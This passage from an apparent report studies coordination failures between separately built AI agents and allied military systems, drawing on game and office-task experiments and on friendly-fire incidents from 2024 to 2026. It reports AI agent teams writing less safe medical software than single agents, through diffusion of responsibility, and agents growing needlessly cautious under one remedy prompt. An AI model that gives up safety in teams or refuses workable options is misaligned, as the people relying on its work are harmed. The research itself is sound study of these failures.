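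Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Its score with near-identical partners was therefore a poor guide to its score with unfamiliar ones, though some of the drop reflects the players, who knew the game but were not experts.

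Three-player games were harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents' scores fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 when all three players came from different training runs. The paper's own method trains an agent to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, which stops moves from acquiring secret meanings. The method made the gap between self-play and cross-play scores much smaller.

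In all of these tests, one team wrote the code for every agent. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether other-play would still work when agents were programmed in different ways. They varied details such as the network type and learning rate to make 22 implementations, and kept the 11 that scored well enough in self-play at the card game Yokai. Agents from the same implementation scored an average of 4.89 with each other, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

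This is encouraging for allies who agree on a training method and let each maker write its own software. But Wolski and colleagues simulated separate makers by varying a single design, and they tested one method in one game. Real makers might also interpret the agreed method differently, or train a weak agent and keep it.

Language models learn from human writing, which includes advice on Hanabi, so they have never had to invent a private code. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the specialised agents' self-play scores and at or below the level of experienced human players. In the main tests, each team was made up of copies of the same model.

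Ramesh and colleagues then mixed models from two developers. In a version of the game where players must keep track of past hints themselves, teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, and in teams of five the one Grok player added about 1.7 points. The mixed teams' scores did not collapse as SAD's did, from 23.97 to 2.52, and shared human conventions are a likely reason. However, the experiment tested only one pairing of models, both from 2025.

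### Two road conventions

An agent can also learn a convention from its training data. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested this with the rule for letting an emergency vehicle pass. They fine-tuned, or further trained, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one on examples of the American convention of moving to the right and the other on examples of the Indian convention of moving to the left. GPT-4 generated the training examples and people reviewed them. In the test, a vision model described each traffic scene to both copies, and each copy then chose an action.

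| Pair of models | Runs that failed to clear a path | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two untuned models | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| One tuned to each convention | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts by a standard method that treats the runs as independent. Forty runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Part of the difference might come from fine-tuning itself, because the tuned models were compared with untuned models rather than with two models tuned to the same country's rule.

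Hammond and colleagues' experiment shows that two copies of one developer's model can become incompatible through further training alone, even though each correctly follows the rule it learned. Two allies that buy the same model and each tune it on their own doctrine could get the same result, and neither would find the problem by testing only its own version. Because the conflict was built into the experiment, it does not show how often such conflicts arise.

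A convention learned in one place can also fail in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a simulated driving policy that learned in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In Boston, one of the cars it controls drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. When the paper's method adapts the policy to Boston, all four cars in the scene keep right and reach their goals.

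Older evidence suggests that separate training does not always cause coordination failures on the road. *Nocturne* (2022), a driving simulator study, took half the cars in each scene from one training run and half from another. Across five runs and 100 scenes, mixing them appeared to cause no extra coordination failures. However, the agents still failed often in scenes where cars had to interact, so they may not have had working conventions that could conflict. The study warns that incompatible conventions could emerge as the agents become more skilled.

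### Language models from different developers

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing separately built systems, because it pairs models from different developers. Its main test is a two-player game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must name it. A right answer earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also stop the game for a point or less.

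"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, provided that both players use the same one. If q is the probability that Bob shares Alice's convention, and Bob guesses, then

average from signalling = 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

points from removing the wall = 10 − 5 = 5

Signalling is better than removing the wall only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger, q is about 0.5, so signalling has an average payoff of zero and Alice should remove the wall.

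Most pairs scored well below 5. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither convention was inherently better, then picked "on" for cat as the usual choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Some other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it could coordinate with a copy of itself. The other models Hayler and colleagues tested had no such consistent convention. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of games, but in only about 5 per cent when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. In the rest of those games, it always turned the light on. Translating the game into German also changed some models' behaviour. Translation can change the convention itself, because several models matched the animals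 to the light in alphabetical order, which puts cat first in English but dog ("Hund") before cat ("Katze") in German.

Wording can help agents coordinate when it suggests only one answer. In a small version of Hanabi, independently written strategies scored almost perfectly together because they all matched A to 1 and C to 2. But in another lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Both are sensible ways to pick a lever that stands out, but the two models fail to coordinate because they pick different ones.

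Hayler and colleagues also had models write complete strategies as computer code, a form that some robot and driving systems use. Each program worked much better with a copy of itself than with the other programs. The programs also seemed more likely to depend on arbitrary conventions than were models that chose one move at a time.

The remedy tested is a short text that every developer adds to its agents' instructions. It tells agents to avoid any action that depends on a convention when an equally good alternative convention exists. With this text, models from different developers consistently removed the wall and earned the safe 5 points. In the wider set of nine games, where each model played with a copy of itself, the text reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It had little effect on most of the programs written as code.

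The same text made agents too cautious in a game that gave them time to form a convention while playing, and they kept taking the safe option. A similar military mistake would be two munitions that both keep circling over a real tank instead of attacking it, though that may still be better than striking a friendly carrier.

### Whether communication closes the gap

Agents that can talk do not have to guess each other's conventions. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between advanced systems to remove many coordination failures, except when agents must decide in a split second or communicating takes too many resources. They add that agents must also know what they need to agree on and connect the same words to the same actions.

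*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on mazes, alone and in pairs, and found that agents performed worse in pairs, even with a full conversation between them. According to the prompt in a follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), each agent gets a map with some squares hidden, the two maps together contain everything needed, and the agents must agree on each move. In the 2025 tests, models that were very good alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In pairs of different models, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation, and weaker models did much better when a stronger one took the first steps.

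*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people but share a resource. Its 77 scenarios cover a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings and food orders. In each, it compares a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents serving one person each, with or without a message channel. It reports the results for each model separately, so the agents in a team had different users but the same developer.

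Messages helped considerably with the computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7 per cent of the best possible result without messages and 30 per cent with them, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. Messages therefore closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the teams without them and the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 2, 12 and 32 per cent, so messages closed a third of the gap.

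In the clinic, Opus 5 teams had the opposite result. They booked urgent patients and rebooked the people displaced in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages, and in 69.5 per cent with them. Agents without direct messages could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

When teams failed, they had often received the information they needed but not used it. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency came in over several calls. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. For 57 per cent, the agent handling the patient had them when it took its last action. The AWACS crew in 1994 also had the information that would have saved the Black Hawks.

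In the group bookings, a message could get lost after delivery. One user in each scenario made a request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of the completed team episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the final order. But the message was visible to that agent when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of them. Orders honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the message was visible, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

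Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of unchanged reruns. No single remedy worked in every setting. Giving one agent sole control over ordering made almost no difference, but adding a lead agent in the computing-budget task improved the Claude teams at every size. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.

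Sharing the same information can cause a failure when agents need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two services, one that can complete six jobs and one that can complete two. If all nine choose independently with the same probabilities, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average. A plan that assigns each agent a service completes all eight. Groups with a shared record of past successes still left capacity unused in all five models. Giving each agent a different number as an extra input reduced the loss, while giving all nine the same number was less effective.

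Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not crowd onto one road.

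Two munitions from the same maker could both dive at the same tank or both wait, because they reason identically from identical facts. An agreed rule based on a difference between them, such as "the lower serial number dives", would prevent this. Building agents separately makes it harder for them to settle on the same choice, but may help when they need to choose differently.

### More capable models and larger teams

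Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, removed differences between developers by running every agent in a team on the same Anthropic model. The agents differed only in their roles. In their clearest case, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No software could do both on the test data, because treating 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs $1,445 a patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

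A single agent generally gave up less than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With the older Opus 4.1, the difference was about 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

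Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference, although a language model labelled them from the transcripts. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task. Similarly, two groups aboard the AWACS each thought the other had to identify unknown aircraft over northern Iraq.

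A group chat helped only some models, and having agents review each other's work was unreliable. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Separately built allied weapons have no obvious equivalent, since few governments would let an ally's system override their own.

The evidence on whether capability helps is mixed. Ramesh and colleagues' mixed Hanabi teams improved when a stronger player joined, and a stronger partner also helped in the mazes. In Hayler and colleagues' game with the light and the wall, more reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often.

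However, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The small model Qwen3-14B made the right choice as both Alice and Bob, while a much larger model from the same family did not. Extra reasoning effort made some models more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. A model cannot work out what its partner's maker chose just by being good at mathematics or coding. At best, a more capable model can detect that it lacks this information and choose an action that is safe either way.

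### From games and office tasks to allied systems

How separately the agents were built varied widely between these experiments.

| Study | What differed between the agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Training run and network design | SAD fell from 23.97 with its own partner to 2.52 with others |
| Wolski and colleagues | Details of the code, under one training method | No clear loss |
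| Hammond and colleagues | Further training of one developer's model | 31 of 40 runs failed |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Developer | Mixed teams scored between the two models' own scores |
| Hayler and colleagues | Developer | Most pairs scored below the safe option |
| Paliskara and colleagues | User | Teams usually did worse than one coordinator |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Role only | Usually less safe than a single agent, by widely varying amounts |

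The lever game applies most directly to allied weapons because its result follows from arithmetic. When systems can act together in several equally good ways and their makers have not agreed on one, good performance in each maker's own tests does not predict how well the systems will work together. For example, two drones on a collision course can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they may collide if their makers chose different sides.

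The failure rates in these experiments do not carry over to armed forces. Researchers chose games full of arbitrary choices to expose the problem, whereas armed forces hold joint exercises, agree many conventions in advance and keep systems apart. The office tasks also gave agents competing users or goals that they could not all meet. Few weapons run on language models, and a trained classifier or flight controller is closer to the small networks that played Hanabi. The office tasks better represent software that plans missions or shares out scarce drones.

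In other ways the experiments were easier than operating in the field. The Hanabi players knew the rules and shared a single score, which gave them the same reward function in the decentralised planning problem, but allied designers may give their munitions different penalties for losing a friendly carrier. Nobody jammed or forged the players' hints, no enemy gained from their mistakes, and a pair that failed lost points and played again.

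The most useful result of these experiments for allies may be the cross-play test, which can expose an incompatibility without explaining how either system works. But the test requires the partner's real system or a faithful copy, which an ally may be unwilling to share. Testing against variants of one's own system is a poor substitute. The Hanabi agent, for example, scored 20.99 with closely related agents but 9.15 with people.

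## Friendly fire and collisions between friendly systems, 2024 to 2026

Human crews can also coordinate poorly with partners they have seldom trained with. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier strike group when it shot down one of the group's own jets in December 2024. People fired in that case, and press reports suggest a human pilot was responsible for the loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, so both incidents are evidence about learned AI only by analogy. A collision in 2025 involved two autonomous boats, but public accounts do not establish whether learned AI was steering either one.

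### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December (GMT) the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis hit back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

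Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the rest of the sequence from the Navy's investigation. At 23:25 the Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier after refuelling other jets. The two crew members watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

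The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook Navy jets for cruise missiles. Several systems that should have corrected the error were faulty or restricted, according to passages of the investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Equipment | What it should have supplied | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cruiser's IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults: stale replies on the display, Mode 5 replies missing, replies not matched to the group's shared radar tracks |
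| Link 16 | Tracks from other units, and each aircraft's report of its own identity and position | Weeks of poor performance and repeated losses, plus a fault affecting the aircraft's own reports |
| The cruiser's radar | Its own view of the air | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | A second view from above | Radar problems |

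Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. The fault in the aircraft's own reports may matter more, because a link can carry other traffic normally while leaving a friendly jet without its label.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. People aboard the cruiser also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

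An invented example shows how much damage such a belief can do. Suppose that nine friendly aircraft approach the ships for every missile, and that a contact shows three suspicious signs: no IFF reply, no position report, and no friendly aircraft due. A missile always shows all three. If everything works, a friendly aircraft shows each sign one time in ten, independently of the others. The multiplication used for the two munitions then gives

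odds of a missile = 1/9 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 111 to 1

which is a probability of 99 per cent. But if the IFF and the position reports have failed completely, every friendly aircraft shows the first two signs, so they have no value as evidence:

odds of a missile = 1/9 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 1.1 to 1

The probability is now 53 per cent. If the crew are also wrong about which aircraft have landed, it falls back to the initial 10 per cent. The contact looks the same on the screen in all three cases. The third sign may not be independent of the others, since a crew who see no friendly symbols have reason to think all friendly aircraft have landed.

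### Who could have stopped the firing

Elsewhere in the strike group, the group's military lawyer noticed at 23:25 that what the group had taken for a cruise missile was marked with blue tracks, which indicate friendly forces. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second launch came about a minute after the first, so only an immediate order could have stopped it. A slower order might still have protected the third jet if the cruiser had decided to fire again.

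The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The AWACS crew was in much the same position in 1994. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet.

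The Gettysburg's separation from the group had made this kind of help less likely. The cruiser had rejoined only three days earlier and took no part in planning the strikes, although it was responsible for air defence. The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit involved, and the air defence commander had not fully approved it. When the Houthis attacked early, the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The cruiser therefore lacked information about both the jets' identity and their activity.

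A strike group official told the investigators that he would have liked a joint sail of more than two days before the deployment. He said the units worked through a list of tasks and never had the chance to discover that something did not work and try an alternative. A joint exercise tests whether crews can work together, as a cross-play test does for AI agents, but it can reveal only the incompatibilities that there is time to trigger.

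More time together might not have revealed the IFF fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the interoperability problem affecting IFF existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. Aegis also had problems with Mode 5 in the 2013 joint test, although no public document connects the two sets of faults. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has begun 15 training initiatives.

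U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little intervention by others on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group, but leaves out the broken equipment. The full investigation covers both the human failures and the equipment, and still holds the captain responsible because the information available to him did not justify firing. That seems at least partly fair, since the broken equipment explains why the jets appeared as "unknown" but not why the crew identified them as missiles. With real cruise missiles arriving that night, though, that mistake was easy to make. It is hard to judge how the investigators divided the blame beyond the captain because the Navy redacted many of their conclusions.

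### Three F-15Es over Kuwait and an F-16 near Hormuz

US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three F-15E Strike Eagles at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, the morning of 2 March in Kuwait. It said the incident happened during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

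The phrase "air defenses" could refer to a missile battery or a fighter. Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, citing three people familiar with initial reports. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which one pilot fired three missiles soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation.

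Some physical evidence fits this report. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has confirmed that the video is genuine, though Newdick thinks it is. Another video shows an F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion. The Aviationist says this points to a heat-seeking Sidewinder, whose warhead weighs about 9 kilograms, compared with 20 to 40 for the radar-guided missiles it considers. The F-15E has no sensor to warn of a heat-seeking missile, so its crew, unlike the Super Hornet crews, may have had no chance to call for a halt. An earlier TWZ article says the survival of all six crew members also suggests small warheads, but it does not rule out a ground-launched missile.

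New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an early commentary, said the general consensus favoured a rival explanation, that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible rather than the F/A-18. A Patriot error would add to the record of friendly fire by automated weapons that began with the shoot-downs of 2003, whereas an F/A-18 pilot at close range would have made a human error more like that of 1994. The published evidence favours the F/A-18 explanation but does not settle the matter, and none of it shows that AI played any part.

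In an interview on Iranian state television in June, three men with hidden faces said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet and in radio silence to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). They claimed the raid so confused the Kuwaiti military that one of its fighters shot down the F-15s. The raid is plausible because Central Command had itself mentioned Iranian aircraft. But the men could not have learned from flying the raid why a Kuwaiti pilot fired, and by June they could have taken the rest of the story from the press. Binnie notes that even the report of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 remained uncorroborated.

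It is still unknown why the Kuwaiti side failed to recognise the F-15s. Both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests that the codes may have been wrong or the system may have malfunctioned, but notes that a missing reply would not normally justify firing, since Western procedures call for a visual check when other means of identification fail. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that he had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make the mistake. His best explanation was that a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had seen what he expected to see, but he thought even this was close to implausible.

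Newdick finds it highly improbable that a pilot would misidentify three aircraft in a row at close range. That is right only if the three mistakes were independent. Suppose a pilot mistakes an F-15 for an enemy once in a thousand encounters. The chance of three independent mistakes in a row would be one in a billion. But if a controller had declared the whole group hostile, or the pilot had decided this after seeing the first jet, one error would cover all three, and the chance would stay near one in a thousand. The number of aircraft lost is therefore weak evidence against the controller theory, though this doesn't show that the theory is true.

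Neither government appears to have published an explanation by December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) covers events as late as September but still relies on Central Command's March statement for the three F-15Es. It is not publicly known whether the Kuwaiti fighter queried the F-15Es, whether they replied, or whether Kuwaiti controllers had the American tracks on their screens.

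Officials have released still less about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command said a preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces, according to the statement quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot ejected and is in good condition, and a full investigation continues.

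### The Saronic and BlackSea boats

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled. Reuters reported that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats.

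According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the drifting boat in the footage appears to be a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea GARC. The Navy already had more than 100 GARCs. The GARC approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the other boat's foredeck and seemed to continue on its course.

This looks like the kind of accident to expect from separately built systems, but nobody has published the facts needed to confirm that it was one. The GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, and it is not clear which mode it was in. If a person was steering, the collision may reveal little about either company's software. It is also unclear whether the boats had a data link between them, or what had stopped the first boat.

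If the GARC was steering itself and relied on shared positions or an agreed plan, it could have misjudged where the Saronic boat was. For example, if the Saronic boat had stalled just after reporting a speed of 15 metres a second, projecting that report forward ten seconds would have placed it 150 metres beyond its actual position. The GARC might then have treated the path through the stalled boat as clear. To avoid this, it would have needed to know that the Saronic boat could no longer carry out its plan, but a message saying so would have had to come from a boat whose software was already failing.

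A simpler possibility is that the GARC's sensors or obstacle avoidance had failed or been switched off. A boat at sea has to avoid drifting logs and disabled fishing vessels, which exchange no data with it, so avoiding a stationary boat in plain view should not require coordination. If the sensors or obstacle avoidance were not working, the GARC would have hit a second GARC adrift in the same place just as hard, and it would not matter that rivals built the two boats.

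Later summaries overstate how well the collision is understood. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the accidents in the tests to software issues and communication failures, with some human error, but does not give separate causes for each accident. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, blames software glitches for both the collision and the capsizing of a support boat. The capsizing was a separate accident on 23 June, in which human error played at least some part: a BlackSea boat under tow accelerated after someone inadvertently sent a command that started its engine. The support boat's skipper ended up in the water but was unhurt.

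### What was missing in each case

The four incidents differ in whose forces they involved and in how much is publicly known.

| Case | Forces involved | Autonomous systems | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, December 2024 | One state: a US cruiser and US jets | No; a human crew with an automated weapon system | Identity on the cruiser's displays, and knowledge of which jets were still flying |
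| Drone boats, July 2025 | One state: a US Navy test with two makers | Yes, though the mode of control is unknown | Possibly the stalled boat's position or intention; possibly nothing that had to be shared |
| F-15Es, March 2026 | Allied states: Kuwait and the United States | None reported | Correct identity, for unknown reasons |
| F-16, December 2026 | One state: two US aircraft | Not stated | Not stated |

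None of the public accounts reports that two sides were following incompatible rules. A stricter rule, such as one against firing on an unknown contact without positive evidence that it was hostile, might still have helped aboard the Gettysburg. But a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, and a crew that spent that minute looking for evidence could lose the ship.

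Only the Kuwait shoot-down and the frigate Hessen's attempt to shoot down an American drone in 2024 were between allies. The best-documented accident happened within one navy, where the cruiser and the jets used the same standards and no release rules limited what they could share, so secrecy cannot explain it. Allies would face the same faults in displays and data links, as well as the problems caused by separately built equipment and release restrictions. A treaty that gave every partner access to every track would therefore still leave much of the danger.

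The Gettysburg's new watch also did not know whether their own equipment was working, a fact that belongs to none of the four parts of common state. They therefore could not tell how much weight to give a missing reply. Software could add the equipment's status to each label, so that a screen or a partner's machine would receive "unknown, IFF faulty" instead of just "unknown". A ship can do this for its own crew without telling anyone else. Sending the status to an ally is harder, because an enemy who intercepted the message would learn that the cruiser cannot recognise its friends.

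## Proposals for coordinating allied AI systems without full disclosure, 2014 to 2026

Much of what allied systems need to know about each other could help an enemy who learned it. A cruiser that tells an ally its IFF is faulty, for example, may also reveal the fault to an enemy. Researchers and governments have therefore looked for ways to coordinate while disclosing less. Allies could agree rules of behaviour, test their systems together, reserve separate blocks of airspace, run calculations on data that stays secret, or use the same software. The evidence on these methods comes mainly from civil drones, satellites and military trials, and only the AUKUS trials described below put shared machine-learning models on several allies' drones.

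### Behavioural standards and published rules

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* recommends to the Pentagon that each service put leaders in charge of interoperability while systems are still in development, and that the department explore behavioural standards as detailed as the procedures that human operators learn. It also recommends that testing authorities use common simulation tools and coordinate their policies so that tests check compatibility. The report distinguishes two classes of conflict between autonomous systems and proposes a "system interoperability continuum", which classifies systems by how interoperable they are with each other. Testers would use this framework to certify that systems due to operate together are interoperable enough.

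A behavioural standard specifies when a drone turns left, whereas a message standard specifies how it reports the turn. CNAS suggests that behavioural standards could cover how systems automatically keep their movements and fire from interfering with each other. For the two munitions, a standard might forbid an attack whenever their labels contradict each other. This rule reveals nothing about either maker's sensors or training data, but it would let more enemy tanks escape attack. If each munition independently mistakes an enemy tank for a friendly vehicle 20 per cent of the time, at least one will do so and stop the attack in 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of cases. An enemy who knew the rule would need a disguise that fooled only one of the two munitions.

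CNAS addressed its recommendations to one country's armed forces, and allies would have to negotiate such standards among themselves. They would also have to check that manufacturers complied, since the US Navy's early Mode 5 sets met neither the American nor the NATO standard.

Global Security Review proposes that allies also publish some of their rules for attacking. Each country would issue an "authority profile" listing the kinds of attack its systems may carry out, the conditions that trigger human review, and ways to recall a pending action. A commander who had read both profiles could learn before the mission that one munition might attack where the other would wait for a human. An enemy who read them could try to create the conditions that make a weapon wait.

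Global Security Review also proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any system in the coalition. This would help when a person notices a mistake in time, as the strike group's lawyer did when the Gettysburg fired on the Super Hornets. But a halt order needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Jamming would stop a weapon designed to halt when it loses the link, and would prevent anyone from halting a weapon designed to continue. The order also needs authentication so that an enemy can't fake it.

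### Joint testing and shared simulation

Allies could run cross-play tests on their systems, as researchers did with the Hanabi agents. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, lists eleven countries that have bilateral test agreements with the United States. Under these agreements, a country can pay to use another's test sites, or the two can test jointly. She expects testing under these agreements to be quicker to arrange than building joint test beds, which would require political coordination and shared budgets. It would also show how willing allies are to exchange the data that AI tests need. Because a test validates an AI system only for the conditions it covers, testing on an unfamiliar foreign range adds evidence that a home range cannot provide.

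Ruling out rare conflicts takes a great many encounters. If two systems conflict in a share f of their encounters, the probability of seeing no conflict in n independent encounters is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below one in a thousand, testers need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

That is 2,995 encounters without a conflict. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so testing every pair to this standard would take about 135,000 encounters, most of which would have to be simulated.

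CNAS argues that shared simulation tools push engineers towards compatible systems even when their teams do not coordinate directly. An ally could also supply its software to a simulator as a sealed program, so that partners could see what it did but not its code or training data. Partners could still learn a lot from its behaviour. For example, a ship's system might fire on unidentified aircraft that come within a set distance, somewhere between 0 and 12.8 kilometres. A partner who tries 6.4 kilometres first, and then halves the remaining range after each result, would find the distance to within 100 metres in seven runs. An enemy who stole those results could keep a drone just outside the limit.

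Simulation can also falsely reassure testers about every system at once, because it covers only the faults they thought to include. If the simulated aircraft always answer IFF queries correctly, all the systems may pass the tests and still fail when an interrogator has an intermittent fault, as the one on the Gettysburg did.

### Reserving planned volumes of airspace

Civil drone operators share airspace with competitors and would rather not disclose their business to them. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) describes three layers of protection against collisions. Operators first plan flights that keep their drones apart. Once airborne, the drones maintain a safe separation, and if that fails, they manoeuvre at the last moment to avoid each other.

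Planning is most developed in drone traffic management. For each flight, an operator reserves one or more volumes, which are blocks of airspace with start and end times, without having to tell other operators what the drone is carrying or why. The industry standard ASTM F3548 governs how the service companies that plan these flights exchange volumes. A shared directory shows each company which others have flights planned nearby, and the companies then exchange the details directly.

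Thompson, Xu and Wei (2023), in *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility*, describe software that chooses the volumes. It simulates flights to estimate how much an aircraft's position varies and draws the volumes generously around those positions. It searches for short routes whose volumes avoid no-fly zones and other operators' volumes.

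In this invented example, one drone flies east and another flies north across its path.

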